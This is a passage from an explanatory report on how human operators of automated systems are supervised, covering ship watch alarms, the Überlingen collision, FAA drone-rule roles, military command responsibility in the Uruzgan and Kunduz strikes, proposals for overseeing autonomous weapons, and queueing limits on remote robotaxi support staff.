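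A second person adds little if they see only the evidence that persuaded the first. Robert Williams, a Detroit man, spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter in a store video. Before the arrest, police showed a set of photographs including his to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same blurred video, so her identification was not independent of the software's match.

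The word "separately" in Article 14(5) addresses part of this problem. The Act's preamble suggests that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it can be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically. A log would show, for example, that the second confirmation came three seconds after the first, but not whether the second person had already seen the first person's answer.

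In this arrangement, both people operate the system and neither is the other's superior. Each checks the other only on the current decision. Members of the two-person crews that Uber used until late 2017 could correct each other on anything, including phone use, but the car did not wait for them to agree. Experiments have tested whether pairs detect more errors than one careful person.

### An alarm that calls someone

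A ship on autopilot at night has an operator much like a safety driver, an officer who watches the sea and the instruments for hours while very little happens. Larger ships must carry an alarm that checks on the officer. It works as follows:

1. The officer has to press a button, or give some other sign of being awake, at an interval that the captain sets between 3 and 12 minutes.
2. If the interval passes without one, a light flashes on the bridge, followed 15 seconds later by a sound.
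3. After another 15 seconds, an alarm rings in the cabin of the captain or a back-up officer.
4. If nobody resets it within a further 90 seconds or so, it rings where other crew members can hear it.

An officer who falls asleep right after pressing the button could sleep for 12.5 minutes before the captain's alarm rings. At 12 knots the ship covers 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) in that time, and the captain still has to get out of bed, climb to the bridge and work out where the ship is. On the 3-minute setting the distance falls to 0.7 nautical miles. Either setting is fine in the open ocean, but only the shorter one is fine near a coast. Officers will find it a nuisance to press a button every three minutes.

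The nuisance matters because people on board can switch the alarm off, including the inattentive people it is meant for. In February 2015 the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland with one officer on the bridge and the bridge alarm off. British investigators found that the officer had been drinking and had lost track of the ship's position. The captain, who had the most to gain from being woken by the alarm, had let leaving it off become normal.

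Unlike a bridge alarm, which monitors the operator, some alerts monitor the hazard and can reach someone other than the operator responsible for it. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Swiss controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated. Two aircraft on his radio frequency were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Collision-warning software at a neighbouring German control centre, in Karlsruhe, alerted a controller there about two minutes before the collision. He tried to phone Zurich about eleven times, but the main phone system was down for maintenance and he could not get through. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

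The German controller noticed and decided quickly, but the warning failed at the sending stage of the time budget. He had no power to act on what he knew. Zurich's software sounded an alarm 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

At Washington National in 2025, a similar alert did reach the responsible controller, though it left him time to say only two sentences. The alert was audible in the background about 20 seconds before impact, when he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but a blocked transmission kept them from hearing part of the instruction.

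People get bored, so automatic alerts are better at detecting rare events, but they also produce false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber added a gaze alarm to detect when operators looked away from the road, and a supervisor judged the alerts.

### The proposed roles for drones

The FAA's draft Part 108 would place an operations supervisor above flight coordinators, the people who watch drones and intervene when necessary. The rule would cover flights beyond visual line of sight, in which the aircraft is too far away for anyone on the ground to see. US companies currently need individual waivers for these flights. The FAA uses "operator" to mean the company, not the person watching the aircraft.

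Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had it since July 10. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened comments in January 2026, but *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* limited the new round mainly to right of way and how aircraft signal their position. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the transport department, told an industry event that what was already public "is very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The two roles will therefore probably remain in the final rule, though their details could change.

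The proposal gives the operations supervisor a great deal of authority. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide, quotes the FAA's description of a person "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe operation of every drone. But the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists the supervisor's duties as making sure that flights comply with the rules and that staff have the right training, which happen mostly before a flight. The public summaries suggest that a company could either seat its supervisor in the control room to watch the coordinators work or give the title to a manager who reads monthly reports.

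Under the proposal, as Pilot Institute describes it, one flight coordinator could watch several drones, and a company delivering packages under the simpler type of permit could have up to 100 aircraft. The drone's manufacturer would state how many aircraft a coordinator can handle. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, whereas Uber, after its crash, let its drivers spend at most four hours of a shift behind the wheel. A coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone.

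The FAA's draft would not require operations supervisors or coordinators to hold an FAA certificate. Michelle Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, objects to this in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* and wants the FAA to certify both roles. Dispatchers, who share responsibility for airline flights from the ground, must pass written and practical tests, while the draft asks drone staff to be "familiar" with airspace restrictions without setting a standard for how they prove it. Her argument is stronger for coordinators, who have to act within seconds, than for a supervisor who mainly checks paperwork. But if the FAA wants the supervisor to correct coordinators while they work, the supervisor needs at least as much skill as they have.

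A more basic objection is that the coordinator may not be able to do much. According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the public comments, industry groups complained that coordinators would only give high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the aircraft by hand, which they said removes human intervention as a safety backstop. These groups also had commercial reasons to object, since existing businesses rely on skilled pilots. And a person suddenly handed manual control of one drone among twenty might well make things worse. But if a command such as "land now" doesn't cover the emergency, a supervisor can't help by waking the coordinator. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and a supervisor with final authority over a drone that nobody can steer would be in that position.

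### Supervisors who operate the machine

Some people with "supervisor" in their title supervise vehicles rather than operators. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, for every vehicle that drives itself without anyone at the wheel. When the vehicle can't continue on its own, it can propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also switch off the automated driving and must contact the passengers when the vehicle has stopped itself for safety. The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously.

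The technical supervisor does an operator's job, watching a machine and approving or rejecting what it proposes. A user approves an AI agent's next step in much the same way, and the technical supervisor can develop the same approval fatigue. The law makes the vehicle's owner responsible for ensuring that the technical supervisor's duties are carried out, but it assigns nobody to watch the supervisor at work. A company that wanted live supervision would have to add another person or plant unsafe manoeuvres among the requests as a test.

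The same confusion between supervisors and operators appears elsewhere. In Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the supervisor is the driver. The rest of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, but the people it describes mostly watch the AI and can override it, so they are operators too. Remote staff who help robotaxis in difficulty are also operators, even if their employers call them something else.

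A person's screen is usually a better guide than their title to whether they are an operator, who monitors machines, or a supervisor, who monitors the people running them. One person can do both jobs, as a tower supervisor does when filling in for a controller, but they then have less attention for the rest of the room.

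## How are operators supervised in a military chain of command?

Every operator in an armed force has a superior, who can be held legally liable for what the operator does. The main rules are Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent breaches of these treaties by the forces under them, to suppress and report any that occur, and to make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, superiors share the blame for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. The US Army lawyer Miller (2021) notes in *Command Responsibility* that the United States has not ratified the Protocol but supports many of its provisions.

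### What a commander should have known

International courts developed these duties into command responsibility, under which a superior can go to prison for crimes that subordinates committed. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out three tests in a 1998 judgment about the Čelebići prison camp:

- The superior had effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Rank alone doesn't prove this.
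- The superior knew, or had reason to know, that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had committed one.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it.

The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter about knowledge, since it covers a commander who "should have known". It also requires that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

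Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. An operator who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter has usually not committed one, so the superior who left that operator on shift for 14 hours is not liable either, though the military can still discipline both. Article 57 of the Protocol comes closer to a duty of live supervision, because it requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. That duty covers honest mistakes and lasts until the weapon hits.

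Live video from the operator's screen could change what a commander had reason to know. Miller holds that commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available to them, and video already playing at headquarters is readily available. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges were more lenient. They would not convict a superior merely for neglecting to find out, but they held that superiors who had alarming information could not escape liability by leaving it unread. On either view, a commander whose headquarters received pictures of an unlawful attack would find it hard to plead ignorance. Live video also strengthens the case that the commander had effective control, if they could reach the operator in time to stop the attack.

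A commander with access to live video doesn't necessarily know what it shows. A headquarters that receives 20 feeds around the clock collects 480 hours of video a day, and nobody can watch more than a fraction of it. Even someone who is watching may not recognize a breach. Video of guards shooting prisoners shows an obvious crime, but a strike on a hospital can look just like a strike on a barracks to someone who doesn't know which building it is. Live access therefore expands what a commander should have known mainly about crimes that are visible on video, and much less about mistaken identity. A rule that treated commanders as knowing everything on their feeds would also give them a reason to switch the feeds off.

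### Uruzgan, February 2010

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show what supervisors did when operators got the target wrong. A remote crew flew the drone in the first strike and an onboard crew flew the gunship in the second, so neither weapon chose its own targets. But investigators recorded in unusual detail who was supervising the crews.

Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, reconstructs the first strike from the official file. At 3 a.m. on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near a village in Uruzgan province to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were preparing to attack. A gunship crew spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, heading toward the village, and a Predator drone crew took over watching them soon after 5 a.m.

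The drone's crew sat in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida watched the same video. Command posts in Afghanistan were following events as well. The crew described what it saw to an air controller on the ground, who stood beside the commander with the authority to order a strike. The descriptions leaned one way:

| What happened | How the crew described it |
|---|---|
| People scuffled beside a vehicle | Potential use of human shields |
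| The passengers got out and prayed | Confirmation that this was the enemy force |
| Analysts reported children near the vehicles | "Adolescents", after a long dispute |
| The vehicles drove west, away from the village | A flanking manoeuvre |

At 8:46 a.m. two helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were by then 21 km from the village. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban persecuted, and had travelled together in the dark for safety. Village elders counted 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. Nobody found any weapons, although the crew had identified three rifles and the analysts had agreed.

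The helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. The crews had just arrived and had not spent the morning building a case that the convoy was hostile. A newcomer was also the one who suspected the valve at Three Mile Island.

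A supervisor's best chance to intervene came during the dispute over children. Two groups of trained observers disagreed about the fact that mattered most, and a supervisor could have ordered that nobody strike until they had settled it. The convoy's direction offered another chance, because attackers who keep driving away from their target become less of an immediate threat. More than three hours passed between the scuffle and the strike, so a supervisor had plenty of time to act.

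The analysts could advise the crew but not overrule it, and the ground commander could refuse to strike but depended on the crew's account of the video. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, wrote that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010), which he found had failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat. The US Air Force (2010) also included operations centres inside Afghanistan in its list of failures.

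Authority was also split, because the ground commander could approve or refuse the strike, but the drone crew's own superiors, who could discipline them, were Air Force officers who were not making that decision. A court applying the law's effective control test might have found that either the commander or the officers had some control, but neither was supervising how the crew interpreted the video.

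Holder sees a deeper cause in the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force. The rules allowed a strike in self-defence against "hostile intent" and defined an imminent threat as one that need not be immediate. The people involved therefore looked for weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movement. They concentrated on meeting these criteria and gave little thought to whether the passengers might be civilians. Holder concedes that one case can't show how common this is. Here, McHale found no breach of the law or of the rules of engagement, so a supervisor who checked only for compliance would have let the strike go ahead.

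General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers. McHale judged that the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's 2009 directive to reduce civilian deaths. Commanders also had ample evidence of civilian casualties but took nearly 12 hours to report it while they sought confirmation.

### Kunduz, October 2015

In the Kunduz hospital strike, the supervisors saw too little. On the night of October 2–3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship was supporting US Special Forces and Afghan troops who were retaking the city from the Taliban. The crew fired on a hospital belonging to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders) because it mistook the hospital for an Afghan intelligence service compound that Afghan troops planned to seize.

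U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) has the fullest record. The gunship that carried out the strike had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so the crew missed its briefing and had no charts marking protected sites. Then the data link failed, though voice radio still worked. The link carried email and was one of the main ways headquarters could follow the aircraft in real time.

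| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | An officer at the air headquarters emails the crew a file with the hospital's location, which never arrives |
| About 01:00 | The crew starts watching the hospital, about 300 metres from the position it was given |
| 02:07 | The crew radios the target's coordinates to headquarters, and nobody acknowledges them |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:19 | MSF staff begin telling military commands that the hospital is under attack |
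| 02:38 | The gunship stops firing after 211 rounds |

The ground team supplied correct coordinates, but the crew had moved to a distant orbit after a threat from the ground. The distance made the aircraft's sensors less accurate, so they pointed to an empty field when the crew entered the coordinates. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital. Later, from directly overhead, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and the sensor pointed to the correct compound. He told the others that he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot, who could hear the exchange, didn't respond.

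That was the aircraft crew's best chance to stop the attack. Instead, they asked the ground team for a better description and learned that the compound had several buildings, an outer wall and an arched gate on the north side, which matched the hospital well enough. Each side relied on the other to have checked the target. The navigator never told the ground team that the coordinates now led to a different compound, and the ground team never mentioned that it could see neither compound and was passing on a description from Afghan troops.

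Headquarters could have intervened at three other times. It had more than seven hours after the email to confirm that the crew had received the hospital's location, and it could have read the location out over the radio. At 02:07 it received the target's coordinates, which were enough to identify the hospital because the building had been on the military's no-strike list for a year. But one minute was too short to write the coordinates down, check them against the list and radio back. A minute might have been enough if the crew had needed an acknowledgement before firing, because they would then have held fire until headquarters replied.

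The remaining chance to stop the attack came after 02:19, with 19 minutes of firing still to come. The commands that took the calls needed almost 20 minutes to realise that their own gunship was hitting the hospital. A standing order to halt all fire in the area before investigating would probably have saved lives. Such an order could leave soldiers without air support in the middle of a fight if a report were false, but here the crew had seen no hostile behaviour around the hospital.

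Live video might have helped less than it seems, because a colonel watching it would have seen what the gunship's crew saw, a T-shaped building with nine people walking around it. The coordinates were more useful, and a computer is well suited to comparing them with a list. That check would not have been enough in Uruzgan, because no list could have shown that the people in three vehicles were civilians.

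The investigators counted 30 dead in November 2015. By the time the military released their report the following April, the toll had risen to 42, including 14 MSF staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). Garamone (2016) reported in *Centcom Commander* that the military disciplined 16 people. MSF had called the attack a war crime, but the military did not, reasoning that the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts" (KPBS, 2016). On that reading, the superiors could not face command responsibility, because their subordinates had committed no crime. Officers who had failed to keep track of the gunship faced the same kind of discipline as any soldier who does a job badly.

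### Five proposals for supervising autonomous weapons

Lawyers and engineers have proposed several ways to keep commanders responsible once weapons choose their own targets. Most would add supervision of the machine rather than of the person who operates it.

| Proposal | How it works | What it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Command reentry | A commander can override the weapon | The machine |
| Responsible command | A commander limits the weapon's use and investigates surprises | The machine during use, the operator before and after |
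| Advance control directive | A commander authorises the weapon's actions beforehand | The machine, and the commander who signs |
| Human and AI proxy operators | A team and its software watch the weapon's AI | The machine, and to some extent the operator |
| SYNTHComm | Engineers write the commander's priorities into the software | The machine |

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp assume armies will field fully autonomous weapons. They want states to build "reentry" pathways into these weapons so a commander can take back a decision when something happens that the machine's data didn't cover. They expect people to hesitate, because overriding a system that is usually right feels like a mistake, and they want states to encourage overrides when circumstances require them. They would hold a person responsible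 for an unjustified override that makes things worse, but not for a reasonable one that turns out badly.

A reentry pathway helps only a commander who knows that something is wrong. The ground commander in Uruzgan could have refused the strike at any time that morning. In Kunduz the voice radio worked, but the commands still needed almost 20 minutes to understand what to stop. The proposed penalty may also discourage the commanders it is meant to help from overriding the machine, because one who wrongly overrides it can expect an investigation, while one who wrongly leaves it alone can say that it was nearly always right.

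Jensen and Sharp give the example of a Russian officer during the Cold War who declined to report a missile warning that his computer rated as highly reliable. He was right to distrust his instruments, because no missiles were coming. A supervisor who insisted on the procedure could have made him send the report, so live supervision can also override an operator's good judgement.

Miller starts from what commanders already do. They don't control every shot, but they decide where, when and under what rules their troops fight. He argues that human control over an autonomous weapon is meaningful if commanders can do three things:

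1. understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to their troops
2. limit at least the area and time in which it operates
3. investigate why it did something unexpected

His example is an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, at hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might add no-fire areas or have a person supervise each attack. The weapon should be instructed beforehand whether to continue or stop if the enemy jams the link.

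Limits like these would have had a good chance of preventing both strikes. If the team in Uruzgan had been able to call self-defence strikes only within, say, 5 km of its position, the convoy would have been far outside the limit. The limit would sometimes protect real attackers, but the team could ask a higher headquarters for an exception, and someone with a fresh view would then consider the strike. Miller also notes that US forces already use digital systems to mark protected places. The gunship's guidance system held no such data for Kunduz. If it had, a warning could have appeared at any point during the 68 minutes that the crew watched the hospital.

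The commander Miller describes relies on training operators beforehand and investigating afterwards. Miller argues that a weapon's error can be unforeseeable only the first time, and that a commander who changes nothing will struggle to claim surprise when it happens again. The same reasoning applies to operators. Researchers have described automation complacency for decades, so a commander who leaves one person alone with a reliable weapon for a whole shift can hardly call the resulting complacency unforeseeable.

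In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders make their decisions well before the action when machines act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for a person to follow. The commander would record these decisions in an "advance control directive", similar to the advance care directive that tells doctors which treatments to give or withhold once a patient can no longer decide. The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing fast weapons down and speeding slow ones up until a person can follow them. The directive would then set out the missions it authorises, the conditions they require, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep.

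The directive lets the commander think in advance, so that thinking doesn't use up the time budget. Devitt also suggests that a higher commander should understand each directive and accept ultimate responsibility for it, which would add some supervision of the commander. Operators get much less supervision. The directive may require troops near the machine to watch it and step in, but nobody checks whether they do.

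Devitt acknowledges a good deal of evidence that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that nobody planned for. A machine at least can't change its mind, and its directive can restrict it to functions that people can plan.

Kunduz is a fair test of the idea because little went to plan that night. The crew left early, the gunship had to change its orbit, and the ground team, which had expected to stay for 24 hours, was still there two days later. A directive that listed reasons to stop would have held up better than a list of approved targets, which would have been out of date. It could, for example, have barred the crew from firing while the data link was down unless headquarters had acknowledged the coordinates.

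*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) comes closest to proposing supervision of the operator. Soldiers would direct the weapons while a separate team monitored the internal activity of the weapons' AI, much as a mahout steered a war elephant while the soldiers on its back fought. The team could switch to a different model or turn the AI off. Software called a proxy would sit near the battlefield, learn from the team and take over if the enemy jammed the link. A simpler program with fixed rules would withdraw the weapon if the proxy became unreliable or ran too long without human supervision.

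While the link works, the proxy also monitors the human team's actions and can alert the team when the weapon's AI seems to be departing from the rules of engagement. These alerts cover the weapon's behaviour, not the team's own lapses, but it would take little more to build a system that monitors operators. Software with a model of how the team normally works could detect when someone stopped responding to alerts and notify a supervisor.

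The proxy's weakness is that it learns from the people it watches. A proxy that had trained with the Uruzgan drone crew might have learned to treat praying passengers as evidence of an enemy force, and its agreement would have made the crew more confident. Feldman and colleagues recommend teams with varied backgrounds and AI models with different training, which should reduce the problem, but they have not tested their concept.

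The newest proposal is *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion essay in Breaking Defense by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University. They argue that asking a person to approve each strike comes too late, because the machine has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the choice. The Uruzgan case supports their argument, although there people had narrowed the choice. By the time anyone asked for a decision, the ground commander had heard hours of description that pointed toward a strike.

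Their model, SYNTHComm, writes the commander's priorities into the software. It treats a machine's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), in which *f* is how quickly something changes. Lasting goals and policy limits sit at the low end and quick reactions at the high end. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), sets how strongly each part shows up in what the machine does. The natural reading is a simple product:

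*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*),

where *S*(*f*) is the machine's actual behaviour. With a weight of 1 on lasting goals and 0.2 on quick reactions, for example, a drone near a town would keep to its mission but respond only weakly to sudden opportunities.

It is hard to see how this model would express a ban. A weapon must obey a rule such as "Do not fire on a hospital" however fast things change, and nobody should be able to turn that rule down to 0.2. Annett and Giordano want to add graded control through fuzzy logic, a mathematics of partial truth, which suits trade-offs better than prohibitions. They also define *S*(*f*) as the machine's behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in a diagram caption, so the model is still at an early stage.

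SYNTHComm does little to supervise an operator. As control moves into the software, the people who configure it take over much of the operator's role, and they can also be tired or overconfident. Their mistakes would be easier to catch, because a reviewer can check a configuration for days before anyone uses it. But one mistake could affect every weapon that runs the software, whereas a drowsy operator's mistake usually affects only the weapons that person controls.

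### What US policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive's central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Annett and Giordano read the directive as requiring human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force. That goes further than the central rule, which does not require anyone to approve each strike. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

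Several provisions help operators before or during the task. The armed services must train them, and the weapon's controls must show its status clearly and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications link must also not select targets that no authorised person had chosen, which Miller cites as a safeguard. None of these provisions requires someone to watch the operator while the weapon is in use, so an officer could meet them all and still leave a tired operator unsupervised.

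The US military has come closer to live supervision in its response to mistaken strikes. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general recommended that strike cells, the teams that run such attacks, adopt procedures against confirmation bias. This is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, and the Uruzgan crew is a good example of it. A 2022 Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm aimed to prevent mistaken identification, partly by addressing such biases. One way to do this is to have someone in the room argue that the target is wrong. That person supervises the operators' reasoning while they work, and needs the authority to object and to delay a strike.

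In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices it had created to carry out the plan. Meanwhile, it is spending heavily on autonomous systems. Annett and Giordano cite a funding request of almost $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They also complain that the military still has no clear standard for how much human involvement is enough.

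## How does tracking technology change what a supervisor can do?

A supervisor used to have to be near the operator, wait for a phone call or, as at Tempe, watch the video afterwards. A live data link removes the need for any of these. When a robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo employee in Michigan, about 3,000 km away, called the emergency services and then directed the car to the side of the road, the NTSB reports.

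The link shortens only the sending stage of the time budget, and one person can notice and judge problems for only so many operators.

### What a distant supervisor can see

A supervisor can receive several kinds of data while the operator works. One is telemetry, the stream of readings a machine sends about itself, such as its speed, battery charge and faults.

| Data | What it reveals about the operator | What it leaves out |
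|---|---|---|
| Position and telemetry | Whether the operator let the machine stray or get too close to something | The operator's reasons, and any lapse while the machine works well |
| Live video from the machine | What the operator could have seen | Whether the operator looked |
| Copy of the operator's screen | Which windows are open, and how long a message has stood unanswered | Whether the operator read it |
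| Keystrokes, clicks and commands | How busy the operator is, and how quickly they respond | Anything during quiet monitoring |
| Decision log | What the operator approved, when and how fast | Whether they had good grounds |

An operator's work is hardest for a supervisor to follow when the operator is quietly monitoring. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, point out that the operator of a drone on a long transit may do nothing that anyone can score. They describe a tired operator who hasn't scanned the displays for nine minutes while a chat message about an important target nearby waits unread. To know that something is wrong, the supervisor needs both a copy of the screen, which would show the message, and an eye tracker, which would show that the operator hadn't looked at it.

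### Bandwidth, delay and missing context

Video takes far more capacity than the other data. A compressed high-definition stream needs roughly 4 megabits per second, whereas a short position report every second needs less than a thousandth of that. If the connection weakens, the supervisor should usually drop the video first. A log entry showing that an operator approved a new route in one second takes very little capacity, and the supervisor may learn more about the operator from it than from an hour of video.

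Delay matters most when a remote worker steers the vehicle. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. At 10 mph (16 km/h), a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a person steering it by video sees it more than a metre behind its true position.

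Most of these companies' staff only advise the vehicle, which decides whether to follow the advice. Their link delays are short compared with the seconds a person needs to look at a scene and answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also plans for requests that go unanswered. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the senator that the truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

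A remote agent can give a wrong answer even over a fast link. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

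Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence was to blame. Both explanations look less likely for an agent in Michigan, because it is Waymo's staff in the Philippines who have slower connections and foreign licences. The agent may have had a poor view or answered too quickly. Four other cars had already driven past the bus, which could have misled anyone who only glanced at the picture. The board's account is preliminary and doesn't explain the mistake.

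A supervisor reading the log live would have seen a plausible answer to a routine question. To catch the error, the supervisor would have had to look at the same scene before the car moved off. The car had already stopped, so asking a second agent would have caused only a short delay, and it is easy to recognise that a question about a school bus is worth that delay.

### How many operators one supervisor can follow

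Researchers who study robots have a standard way to estimate how many machines one person can run, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists, proposed it in 2003. Let *NT* be the neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and *IT* the interaction time, which is how long the operator then spends on it. The fan-out is

*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

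If a drone flies well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of work, its operator can run ten drones, turning to each in rotation. This assumes that every drone needs help exactly when the operator is free. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people control drones, and her colleagues later added the time a machine spends waiting, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

With half a minute of waiting, the same operator can run only seven drones.

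The formula works for supervisors if operators take the place of machines. Suppose each operator raises one alert an hour and the supervisor spends two minutes on each alert. The operator then works for 58 minutes between alerts, and 58 / 2 + 1 = 30. A simpler way to write this is

*N* = 60 / (*a* × *h*),

where *a* is the number of alerts per operator per hour and *h* the minutes each one takes.

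With 30 operators, alerts take up all of the supervisor's time. With 20, they take up 40 minutes of each hour, leaving 20 minutes for a difficult case or for two unprompted 30-second looks at each operator. The supervisor can skip these looks when an alert arrives.

A supervisor can also have too few operators. Sibley and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cummings and Carl Nehme that used logged inputs to measure how much of the time drone operators were busy. Operators performed best when they were moderately busy and worse at either extreme. The study didn't test supervisors, but a supervisor with three operators would be busy for only six minutes an hour and could easily lose focus too.

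### Alerts that arrive together

Alerts don't wait for the supervisor to be free. If they come at random and each takes the same time, the average wait is

*h* × *b* / 2(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With one two-minute alert per operator per hour, the results are:

| Operators | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 33% | 30 seconds |
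| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Whether 20 operators is a sensible number therefore depends on how much time the supervisor has to act. In the earlier drone example, the supervisor had 120 seconds to stop the drone. The average wait would take up all of that time with 20 operators, but would leave 90 seconds with ten.

False alarms from a gaze detector cut the number of operators per supervisor much further. The detector in the earlier example raised about four alarms an hour for each operator, and nearly three of them were false. If each alarm takes two minutes, one supervisor could handle seven operators with no free time, or five with a third of the hour free.

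Assuming that alerts arrive at random is also optimistic, because one cause can make every operator need help at once. If 20 operators raise an alert in the same minute, the supervisor reaches the last of them after 38 minutes.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

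According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, who proposed judging operators by safe distance, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

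A supervisor who answers operators has the same kind of queue as these agents. A control room staffed for an average day will be short of people in a crisis, when a quick answer matters most. Of the seven companies, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has the most direct remedy. According to its letter to the senator, it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A control room could similarly land some drones when its supervisor falls behind. It would have to do so early, because in San Francisco the cars were already on the road when the signals went dark.

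### Letting software sort the alerts

In automatic triage, software decides which alerts a supervisor sees, and in what order. The simplest version sorts them by the time left before harm occurs. Suppose two alerts arrive together, for problems that will cause harm in three minutes and ten minutes, and each takes two minutes to handle. A supervisor who starts with the more urgent one finishes both in time, but starting with the other means finishing the urgent one a minute too late.

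Triage can also group alerts that share a cause. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the blackout, so staff might have had to free some cars before others. Agents who treat each car as a separate case may not notice this. Software that showed the cars on one map would help. After the blackout, Waymo told city supervisors that it had begun creating a triage-type system for prioritising problems.

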